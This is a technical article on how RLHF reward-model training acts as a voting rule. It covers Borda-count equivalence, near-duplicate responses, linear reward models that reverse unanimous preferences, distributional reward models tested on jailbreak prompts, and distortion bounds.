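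$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[P(y\succ z)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, its average share of wins against a randomly drawn rival. The left-hand side is the average share that the fitted scores predict. The best fit can therefore mispredict every individual pair, as long as it matches each response's average.

Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over the rivals z. A response with fitted score t has Borda score f(t), and f is the same for every response. Because σ always increases, f does too, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

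Sometimes no finite scores minimize the loss. If everyone prefers one answer to all the others, for example, raising that answer's score always lowers the loss. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that the result still holds when developers add a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the best scores finite.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the real win shares follow the model being fitted, in which case the fitted ranking is the true one. In 2009 Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the result in roughly the form above, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF, where the old assumption usually fails. Even if each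 annotator's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, a mixture of different annotators' choices generally does not, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

### The nine people's reward model

In the earlier example of nine people, five rank A over B over C and four rank B over C over A. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit puts A 1.02 points above C and B 1.52 points above C.

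| Pair | Share of the nine | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 56% | 38% |
| A over C | 56% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model matches each answer's average win rate (56% for A, 72% for B, 22% for C), but it gets all three pairwise rates wrong and predicts that most people prefer B to A when most prefer A. The unanimous vote for B over C pushes their scores far apart, while the four people who prefer C to A keep A's score from rising far above C's. A single scale can fit both facts well only if A is between B and C.

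Training then carries this ranking into the language model. At the optimum, the probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr). The ratio of new to old probability therefore rises with the score r and follows the Borda order. If the three answers start out equally likely, at β = 1 the trained model gives B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. At β = 10 it gives B about 99% of the time. Without C among the options, the same nine people and β = 10 produced A about 90% of the time.

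The ratio describes the change from the starting model, so the final probabilities also depend on that model. If it gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the same scores at β = 1 leave A at 60%, raise B to 33% and cut C to 7%.

Shirali and colleagues prove that direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, orders the ratios the same way. Stanford's chapter describes the ratios as proportional to the Borda scores, which is more than the proof supports. B's Borda score is 1.3 times A's, but at β = 1 training multiplies B's probability by a factor 1.66 times as large as A's.

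### Compromise or blandness

Halpern and colleagues describe the typical Borda winner as a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to. They also note the classic criticism that an answer everyone mildly approves of can beat a distinctive one that some people love and others hate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an answer's Borda score is its average percentile across people, which helps to explain both views. The percentile replaces a person's utility for the answer with the share of the pool that the person likes less, counting ties as half. Percentiles stay between 0 and 1, so an answer that would ruin someone is penalized no more than one that the person merely likes least.

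In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, so the majority gains a little and the students who need the grant lose a lot. A majority vote would have the same result, and the same objection applies to any rule that ignores how much people care. But a rule that counted how much people care would give the most influence to those with the most extreme preferences.

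Another of their examples shows a problem specific to the Borda count. Of three answers, the first gives 60% of people a utility of 10 and the rest 0. The second gives 90% of people 3 and the rest 1, and the third gives everyone 2. The first answer beats each of the others by 60% to 40% in a majority vote and has the highest average utility, at 6 against 2.8 and 2. Yet the second has the highest Borda score, 0.60 against 0.57 for the first, so the reward model ranks it first. Someone who cares most about the worst-off would also reject the first answer, which gives 40% of people nothing, but would choose the third instead of the second.

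Shirali and colleagues illustrate what they call "mediocrity promotion" with an example about summaries. One third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short both have a higher average reward than medium, but medium has the highest Borda score. The effect is very small if users choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Medium then beats each rival by 50.3% to 49.7%, and the fitted reward puts it only about 0.01 points ahead. If each user always picks the option they prefer, medium beats each rival two to one, but majority rule then selects it too.

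They also tested the effect on a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the possible replies as competing responses and estimated how Republicans, Democrats and people who lean toward neither party would value each one. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although each group ranked it only second or third. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. The two rules can therefore disagree on real opinions, although people do not need to agree on one answer about their own next car.

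Compromise may suit some questions better than others. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) cites the political theorist David Miller's argument that the Borda count often works well but that key moral decisions may call for majority rule. The paper contrasts choosing the best way to explain a maths problem with choosing the best way to discuss a conspiracy theory, but a single reward model applies the same rule to both.

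### How sampling and labelling change the rule

An answer's Borda score depends on the pool of rivals it is compared with. If C makes up less than a ninth of the responses that the nine people compare, A has a higher Borda score than B and wins. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the annotators value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. If the third answer's share of the pool rises from 2% to 4%, with the other two equally common, the trained model's top answer changes from the second to the first. This dependence on the pool remains even with infinitely many comparisons. Developers usually draw the pool from a language model, so the responses that model tends to produce help determine which answer wins. Near-copies of one answer can distort the result for the same reason.

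When developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, each win share becomes 0 or 1. A response's average win share is then the fraction of its contests that it wins, so the voting rule becomes Copeland's. These labels also hide how close each vote was. If A beats B by 5 votes to 4, the win looks unanimous, and the fitted gap between their scores keeps growing until a penalty or the end of training stops it. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward-model training in general to computing Copeland winners, a comparison that fits majority-labelled data.

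How closely the rule matches Copeland's depends on the size of the panel. Suppose three annotators, drawn at random from a population split like the nine people, vote each time a pair comes up. The majority label favours A over B 58% of the time, up only slightly from 56% with single annotators, and B still wins. A wins only if the majority label favours it over B more than two thirds of the time, which takes a panel of at least 15.

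*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF matches pairwise majorities and selects Condorcet winners if only one person labels each pair. This is compatible with the Borda theorem, though it appears to contradict it, because a single label makes every win share 0 or 1, as majority labels do. But the majority for each pair is then one person's preference, and a random member of the nine prefers B to A 44% of the time.

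### Hidden context

In a paper posted in December 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or mood, or the instructions the annotator received. The Borda theorem covers all of these because its proof doesn't depend on why the choices conflict. If the hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every response, the Borda order matches the order of average utility, and fitting one score does no harm. The two orders can differ when some responses divide people more than others.

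Distributional preference learning gives each response a distribution of possible scores. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and the other spreads probability over ten fixed score levels. The model is trained to maximize the probability that a score drawn at random from the preferred response's distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. The spread is meant to capture disagreement rather than a shortage of data, so it would remain with unlimited comparisons.

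The experiment used a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Most of the harmful requests were in the harmlessness part, so at first the reward models could predict from the prompt which standard applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the original standard, it agreed with the human labels 63% of the time.

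They then fine-tuned reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the reward model scored one safe response and one harmful one. The jailbreak rate is how often the harmful response scored higher. Helpfulness accuracy is measured on ordinary prompts, and is how often the response that annotators judged more helpful scored higher.

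| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

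The cautious versions score a response by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution. A harmful but useful answer has a wide distribution, so its bottom end is low. The improvement came entirely from this caution, because without it the distributional models had more jailbreaks than the standard one. The models did detect the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. In the mean-and-variance version, responses explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined.

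The researchers did not train a chatbot on these rewards, so the results show only how reward models rank pairs of answers, on data deliberately relabelled to sharpen a conflict. Scoring by the bottom 1% is also in effect a new voting rule, close to the egalitarian one, in which the harshest judges can nearly veto an answer. That suits requests for bomb-making instructions, but on matters of taste it would make answers blander than the Borda count does. The later *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits several reward models whose votes on each pair split in roughly the same proportions as the annotators' votes.

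### Losses that match other rules

Developers who dislike the Borda count could keep the data and change how they combine it. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the share of people who prefer one response to another, then applying a voting rule to the predictions. This works for the Borda count and for Copeland's rule, which need only those shares. It doesn't work for rules such as plurality, which counts first choices. For example, if two people rank three answers b-a-c and c-a-b, they split evenly on every pair. The same is true if they rank them a-b-c and c-b-a, but a gets no first choices from the first two rankings and one from the second two.

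*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) builds other voting rules into the loss. One is the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. For the nine people, A-B-C contradicts 8 of the 27 judgments and B-A-C contradicts 9, so A comes first. Let Δ be the score of the annotator's preferred response minus the score of the other. The standard loss is log(1 + e^(−Δ)), and the Soft Kemeny loss is 1/(1 + e^(Δ/τ)), where τ is a small positive number that sets how sharp the curve is. If the model scores the preferred response 10 points below the other, the standard loss is about 10, but the Soft Kemeny loss is never more than 1. As τ shrinks, the total Soft Kemeny loss approaches the number of contradicted judgments.

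An and colleagues' other loss, Soft Copeland, uses an S-shaped curve that levels off on both sides, plus a penalty on large gaps between scores. They prove that for one pair in isolation it agrees with the majority, as the standard loss does. They also prove that, in the limit, a response's total on this curve equals its wins minus its losses, but the model's own scores determine those wins and losses, not the voters. When the curve is very steep and the penalty very small, minimizing this loss also amounts to minimizing the number of contradicted judgments, which is the Kemeny rule. The Copeland and Kemeny rules pick the same winner whenever there is a Condorcet winner, but can differ otherwise.

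The experiments used artificial preferences over 5, 7 or 9 alternatives, each with its own unconstrained score. The standard loss failed to find the Copeland winner when majorities were circular or nearly tied, and its rankings were far from the Kemeny ranking for all four kinds of preferences tested. Soft Kemeny's rankings were consistently closer. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when majorities were stable but was sensitive to near-ties. When An and colleagues mixed several hidden groups of voters, the standard loss often missed the Condorcet winner, while Soft Kemeny always found it.

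These tests confirm that the loss determines the voting rule, but they involve no language model or human annotators. Capping the loss also has a drawback, because the Soft Kemeny curve is nearly flat for pairs that the model confidently ranks in the wrong order. Training therefore hardly corrects those pairs, whereas the standard loss continues to correct them.

### How training differs from an election

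Dai and Fleisig list the ways in which RLHF differs from the elections that voting theory usually describes.

| Election | RLHF | What this weakens |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of candidates | Unlimited possible responses, of which annotators see a sample | Results about a single winner; any Borda score, which holds only for one pool |
| Every voter ranks every candidate | Each annotator compares a few pairs | The Borda theorem's assumption of unlimited data; worst-case welfare bounds based on full ballots |
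| The result is one or more winners | The result is a score for any response to any prompt | The assumption that each response can have its own score |
| The voters are known and fixed | Annotators may not represent the users | Any guarantee about "all voters" or "the majority" |

The largest gap between theory and practice arises because reward models must score new responses. A model that learned a separate score for every response could not do this, so real reward models compute scores from shared parameters. But the Borda result requires unrestricted reward functions, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes. With shared parameters, the learned scores can reverse even a unanimous preference.

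Some axioms have no clear counterpart in RLHF. Dai and Fleisig give the example of the requirement that an alternative with a majority of first choices must win, which doesn't carry over because RLHF isn't meant to choose one winner. They also consider strategic voting less pressing, because there are so many alternatives and because, in related work on classifiers, about 10% of the people supplying the data had to coordinate to have a substantial effect.

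They rewrite other axioms to cover unseen responses and a whole population of voters. Unanimity, for example, now requires that if everyone in the population prefers one response to another by more than some margin, the preferred response must score higher by more than that margin. This version is stricter than the original because it applies even if annotators never compared the two responses.

Their version of Condorcet consistency is less convincing. It requires the reward model to rank one response above another when the average utility difference across the population exceeds a margin. They present this as capturing majority preference, but the average and the majority can favor different responses. If five people gain 1 from a response and four lose 2, most people prefer it but the average is negative, so a reward model that satisfies their definition can still rank it below the alternative.

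## How duplicate answers and limited reward models distort the vote

An answer's Borda score depends on the other answers in the pool, so changing the pool can change the winner. Of the same nine people, five rank A over B over C and four rank B over C over A. Suppose we add A′, a slightly clumsier wording of A that everyone ranks just below A. With four answers, a first place earns 3 points, a second 2, a third 1 and a last 0.

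| Answer | Points from the five | Points from the four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| A′ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 8 |

B won when there were three answers. Adding A′, a clumsier copy of A, makes A win, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. All nine people prefer A to A′, which gives A nine extra points, but only four prefer B to A′, so B gains four. The two wordings of the same answer finish first and third.

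Copies as good as A can also put it ahead of B. If people can't tell a copy from A and choose between the two at random, each copy adds 4.5 points to A on average and 4 to B, so seven copies are enough to overcome B's original lead of three points.

RLHF can easily produce several rewordings of one answer because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, the language model supplying the responses concentrates its probability on a few meanings and styles. The same answer may be paraphrased, reordered or lengthened. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to catch, and how many remain depends on sampling and filtering as much as on anyone's preferences. Someone who could add responses to the pool could also deliberately promote an answer by adding reworded versions of it.

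### Giving near-copies less weight

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define robustness to near-duplicate responses. For any tolerance δ, there must be a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one moves no existing score by more than δ, and the two near-copies score within δ of each other. This is stricter than independence of clones in voting theory, which concerns only the winner. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit does not meet this definition, even when the data contain the true win share for every pair.

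Their repair gives each response a weight. It treats responses as points in a space where distance measures difference. In practice these points are embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. A response's weight w is the share of the whole space that is closer to it than to any other response in the sample. The new loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses:

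$$-\sum_{y,z}w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{y}w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

The last term is the usual small penalty on large scores, with each response weighted in the same way.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three responses at corners of a unit square. The corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) each get a weight of 0.375, and (1, 0), which lies between them, gets 0.25. Adding a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Together they have 0.42, a little more than the original had alone, while the other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The closer the copy is to the original, the less the pair's combined weight differs from the original's earlier weight, and the less the other two weights change.

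The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, in which each rival counts in proportion to the space it represents. Suppose A, B and C each have a weight of one third, A′ takes part of A's third, and people choose between A and A′ at random. A's weighted score is then 0.54 and B's is 0.65, the same as without A′, so B still wins.

The result depends on that last supposition. The proof assumes that each annotator's utility changes smoothly with distance and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so people who see two nearly identical responses choose almost at random. In the table above, by contrast, all nine people pick A over A′ every time. If A′ also takes as large a share of the joint weight as the newcomer does in the square, A's score rises to 0.69 and A wins again. A single typo in A′ could produce this unanimous preference, since it barely moves the embedding but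 gives every annotator a reason to choose A.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, romance received the highest average reward on the original data, but art did after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted loss, the averages for the three topics hardly changed. The researchers say that the test doesn't show how common near-copies are in real data, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so sharply by topic.

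The method still depends on someone's choice of similarity measure. "Take this with food" and "Do not take this with food" share most of their words, and if an embedding put them close together, the loss would treat them as near-copies. The weights also measure the volume of the region each response represents, which has no obvious connection to what people care about. A garbled response with no close neighbours can represent a large region, so a win over it would get a large weight.

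The theory also needs many comparisons of every pair of responses, but in practice a response often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one alternative, which again requires a measure of similarity.

### Rewards built from shared features

If each response's score can be set independently, training at least satisfies unanimity, because the Borda count does. Real reward models compute scores from shared parameters, so they lose that guarantee. One common design removes a language model's last layer and uses the rest to turn each response into a list of features. A new last layer then computes the reward as a weighted sum of those features.

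*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* calls its simplified version of this design linear social choice. The features are fixed, each person's utility is a weighted sum of them, and training chooses one set of weights for the learned reward. Such a reward cannot produce every ranking. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give the example of three responses described by a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can rank them in increasing or decreasing order of that feature, but it can never rank the middle one above both others.

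In linear social choice, some choice of weights reproduces each person's own ranking. Even so, the *Axioms* paper proves that the best-fitting weights can reverse a preference everyone shares. This happens for some sets of responses and people under the standard loss, and under any other convex loss that never decreases as a mistake grows.

### A limited budget

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a one-voter example. Suppose there are three responses, and the voter values each unit of a response's first feature at half a point and each unit of its second at one point.

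| Response | Features | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Z | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 |
| Y | (0, 0) | 0 |

The person ranks X over Z over Y. We then fit two weights to the three comparisons, requiring their squares to add up to 1. The person's own weights, scaled to meet this requirement, rank all three pairs correctly, but another pair of weights has a lower loss.

| | Person's own weights | Best fit |
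|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.45, 0.89) | (1.00, 0.06) |
| X's lead over Y | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| X's lead over Z | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| Z's lead over Y | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Total loss | 1.68 | 1.34 |

The best fit puts Y above Z, although the only opinion in the data on that pair favors Z. Because the weights are restricted, more weight on one feature leaves less for the rest. Z and Y are so close together that no permitted weights can separate their scores by more than 0.14 points, which would lower that pair's loss from 0.69 (a tie) to 0.62. Putting weight on the first feature lowers the loss by more on both comparisons that involve X. Hollender and Kraiczy conclude that comparisons have more influence when many others point in the same direction or when the two responses are far apart.

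Without the restriction, the failure would disappear in this example, because multiplying the person's own weights by a large number would bring every loss close to zero. But developers often penalize large weights, and when voters disagree, too large a lead increases the loss even without a penalty. If two thirds of voters prefer one response to another, the loss on that pair is lowest when the preferred response leads by 0.69 points, and it rises beyond that.

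### Principles that agree and are overruled

In Hollender and Kraiczy's model, each voter is a principle, such as one from a constitution, by which responses are compared. Unanimity is a more practical requirement for principles than for people, because hundreds of annotators will rarely all agree on a pair of responses, while three principles often will. If one response is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another, it should get a higher reward.

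They show that four responses and two principles are enough for a violation. In the following example, each response has one score out of 100 for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For each pair of responses, two thirds of the judgments are based only on helpfulness and one third only on harmlessness.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Learned reward, relative to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 80 | 0 |
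| Q | 51 | 81 | −0.04 |
| R | 54 | 64 | 0.33 |
| S | 90 | 20 | 0.83 |

Q beats P on both principles, so every judgment between them favours Q, but the reward model with the lowest possible loss ranks Q below P. Its weights are about −0.016 per point of helpfulness and −0.024 per point of harmlessness. Both are negative, even though no judgment in the data counts against either quality.

The contested pairs cause this. R is only 4 points more helpful than P, but it wins two thirds of the judgments, the same share as S, which is 40 points more helpful. A reward based on helpfulness alone would give S ten times R's lead over P. A negative weight on harmlessness improves the fit by raising R's reward. It also raises S's reward too much, so the fit adds a negative weight on helpfulness to compensate. The scores of P and Q differ too little for their comparison to prevent this.

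The error on Q is small, but a reward model also has to score new responses. With these weights, a response that scored 100 on both principles would get a reward of −1.28, and one that scored 0 on both would get 2.74, more than three times the reward of S. Training a language model to maximize this reward would push it towards answers that are neither helpful nor harmless.

### More flexible rewards and more even data

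Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward function does not solve the problem if its flexibility has a fixed limit. For polynomials of degree k, they construct a violation with k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a weighted sum (degree 1), 32 for degree 5 and 10,102 for degree 100. For every degree, the construction needs only two principles and a two-to-one split of the judgments. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of their parameters, where the number of responses grows roughly with the cube of the layer's width. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture behind language models.

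Their other approach is to change the comparisons. Linear social choice compares two responses by the difference between their feature lists, which has a direction and a length. In the four-response case, the difference between P and S is 51 times as long as the one between P and Q. All five contested comparisons point roughly the same way, towards more helpfulness and much less harmlessness, and only the P–Q comparison points towards more of both.

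Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity holds again if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all have the same length and involve at least two voters whose weights point in different directions. Each voter's loss then depends only on the length of the learned weights and on the angle between them and that voter's own weights, and it falls as the angle narrows. If the learned weights misrank a direction that everyone favours, turning them some amount towards it narrows their angle with every voter's weights and so lowers every voter's loss. The original weights therefore could not have been the best fit. The guarantee also covers pairs that are missing from the data.

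Developers can easily make the differences equal in length by dividing each one by its length before computing the loss. The proof also holds when lengths vary within a fixed limit, if they follow the same distribution in every direction and for every voter. But if differences are longer in some directions than in others, unanimity can fail with the standard loss even when the comparisons cover all directions evenly. Even coverage is harder to achieve because an embedding may have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a developer would need.

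However, adding one comparison to the four-response data can help. Suppose one response scores 100 on both principles, another scores 0 on both, and all judgments favour the first. The difference in scores is so large that the best fit must give the two weights a positive sum, and any such weights also put Q above P.

Spreading the data evenly across pairs does not guarantee majority consistency, which requires training to produce the ranking formed by the majority verdicts on all pairs whenever the reward model can represent it. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this property is always desirable. If 51% of judgments favor the more helpful answer and 49% the more harmless one, training must rank answers by helpfulness alone. A shift of two percentage points would require ranking them by harmlessness alone, though many developers would prefer a blend of the two.

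When the data is designed to cover an embedding evenly, the embedding's geometry determines what counts as even. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether any embedding offers a meaningful standard for this, a question that the clone weights also raised.

### Rules that guarantee unanimity

The *Axioms* paper tries replacing the loss. Counting only the majority's verdict on each pair ensures majority consistency, but the paper proves that no rule that uses only majority verdicts can guarantee unanimity in linear social choice. Such a rule treats a 51% majority the same as a 100% one. When the majorities form a ranking that no weighted sum can produce, the rule has to reverse at least one of them, and whichever verdict it reverses could have been unanimous. Majority labelling, which many developers already use, therefore doesn't guarantee unanimity. Choosing the attainable ranking that contradicts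 the fewest individual judgments, as the Kemeny rule would, doesn't guarantee it either.

The paper's own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, works as follows.

1. Count how many two-way contests each response wins, and list every unanimous preference.
2. For first place, take the response with the most wins that some set of weights could put there while respecting every unanimous preference.
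3. Fill second place in the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continue to the end.

This method satisfies unanimity and majority consistency. It also ranks a response first whenever more than half the voters do, and never demotes the winner because a voter has ranked it higher. It needs only the pairs that voters rank unanimously and the response the majority prefers in each pair, not everyone's full ranking. Developers could estimate both from samples.

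In the four-response case, the rule returns S, R, Q, P. Q now ranks above P, but the order is just the ranking by helpfulness, and the one-third of judgments based on harmlessness had no effect on it.

The amount of computation also grows quickly. Each test of whether a response can take a place is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that is easy to solve when small. The number of tests grows with the square of the number of responses, so 1,000 responses could need about half a million tests. Nasipuri and colleagues add that the rule may return nothing if people's rankings don't fit the linear model, because there may be no weights that respect every unanimous preference.

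Their alternative always has a solution. It adds a separate correction, or slack, to each response's weighted sum, and a single linear program finds the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms. In the one-feature example with values 0, 1 and 2, adding 1.001 to the middle response puts it first. If the majorities form a cycle, the method drops enough majority verdicts to break it but keeps every unanimous one.

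They also work out when no slack is necessary. Each preference that the axioms protect gives a difference, which is the preferred response's features minus the other's. Some weighted sum of the features satisfies all of these preferences unless the differences, multiplied by non-negative numbers that are not all zero, can add up to zero. In that case, the reward would have to be positive for every difference but zero for their multiplied total, which is impossible. If there are no more responses than the number of features plus one, and the features have no special alignment, a solution always exists.

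A new response has no correction of its own, so developers can only use the weighted sum, and the guarantee no longer holds. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second program that also penalizes the weighted sum for each protected preference it fails to satisfy by a set margin.

### How much this matters for large reward models

Nasipuri and colleagues also tested real judgments from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for divided groups. In each election, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. For each trial, the researchers pooled 500 elections, or 2,000 statements, and described each statement by 768 features from a fixed embedding model. They then counted how often each learned weighted sum of these features reversed a preference.

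| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit | 2.2% | 22.7% | 17.5% | 50 minutes |
| Smallest slack | 0.7% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5 minutes |
| Slack plus penalty | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 12 minutes |

Standard training therefore overrules unanimous groups on real data, though only about once in 45 cases. The gap is larger for ordinary majorities. The comparison favours the new programs because they directly optimise the quantity in the table. The researchers also counted reversals on the same rankings they had used for fitting, so the table doesn't show which method would do best on new statements. Five people are also more likely to be unanimous than a whole population.

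These are weighted sums over a frozen embedding. Developers often train the whole network, which can adjust the features as well as the weights, and a modern reward model has far more capacity than the functions in Hollender and Kraiczy's proofs. Its training data are also far larger, and the same parameters must fit comparisons on many thousands of prompts. The proofs show that a violation can exist for each of the limited models they cover, but not how often one arises in data that weren't constructed to produce it.

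Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF performs well in practice, although theoretical work finds that it violates almost every basic axiom. They argue that it does satisfy majority and Condorcet consistency under mild assumptions. But as Nasipuri and colleagues note, their analysis lets the reward function take any form, so it doesn't address failures caused by shared parameters.

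A richer representation can also increase part of a reward model's loss, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. The paper splits the avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from giving the same score to responses that people can tell apart. The other comes from disagreements that no single score per response can fit, such as a Condorcet cycle. If the representation merges two of the three responses in a cycle, the cycle disappears, and separating them brings it back. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot conversations, adding dimensions to the representation shrank the first part of the loss and increased the second. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

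That is a weak argument for smaller reward models. If a richer representation keeps every distinction that a coarser one makes, it can reproduce any reward the coarser one allows, so its best achievable loss cannot be higher. If the total loss rises as dimensions are added, the cause must be limits on the fit or imperfect fitting. The growing second part is disagreement that was hidden in the coarser model.

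A reward model with more capacity should therefore reverse unanimous preferences less often, at least among the responses that annotators compared, because its fit is closer to the Borda ranking. More capacity doesn't remove the distortion from clones, because the Borda ranking itself changes when the pool contains seven rewordings of one answer.

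## What comparisons cannot reveal, and training toward a lottery over answers

Even a reward model with unlimited capacity, trained on unlimited comparisons from a pool without near-copies, would not learn how strongly people prefer one answer to another. For example, if we measure the utilities of the same nine people on a scale from 0 to 1, two different sets of utilities fit their rankings.

| | A | B | C |
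|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: each of the five | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Case 1: each of the four | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Case 1: total** | **5** | **7** | **2** |
| Case 2: each of the five | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Case 2: each of the four | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Case 2: total** | **8.2** | **4.5** | **3.6** |

B has the highest total in the first case and A in the second. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, a developer cannot determine which case is real from any amount of data.

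### What inconsistent choices reveal

People sometimes pick the answer they like less, and they do so more often when two answers are close. The Bradley–Terry model, applied to one person at a time, says that a person with utilities u(y) and u(z) picks y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). Here σ is the logistic function used in reward-model training, and a larger η means that people pick the answer they like more with greater consistency. At η = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. If the gap is only 0.2, they pick it 73% of the time.

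These slips carry information about how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. In the first case, the five prefer A to B by only 0.4 and pick A 88% of the time, while the four prefer B by a full point and almost never pick A. Overall, A wins 49% of comparisons with B in the first case and 67% in the second. In both cases, the answer with the higher total now wins most comparisons.

The method fails when a few people care a lot and many people care a little. Suppose a fifth of the population values one answer, a, at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it raises the probability that a person picks the preferred answer from 50% to 99%, while the majority's raises it to 62%. One strong preference therefore counts for about as much as four weak ones. Since the majority is four times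 as large, a wins only about half its comparisons against each rival, even though its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

The problem arises because the curve flattens. If the chance of picking an answer rose in a straight line with the utility gap, average win rates would reveal average utilities. Halpern and colleagues note that with any other curve, comparisons cannot reliably identify the better answer, even when there are only two.

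### How much welfare a rule can lose

Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility that any answer could achieve and the average utility that a rule achieves from comparisons alone. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always achieves the highest possible average utility.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that if each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

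$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Their proof uses a population like the one above. With 100 answers, a ties with each of the other 99, and those 99 tie with one another. The data contain no clue about which answer is special, so a rule can only guess, and at η = 5 a guess yields about 2.5 times less than a does.

Reward-model training without a drift penalty always ends at the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that the Borda winner's distortion is at most the square of the expression above, and at least about η when η is large.

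| Sharpness η | Chance of picking an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Best guarantee possible for any rule | Upper bound for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 25 |

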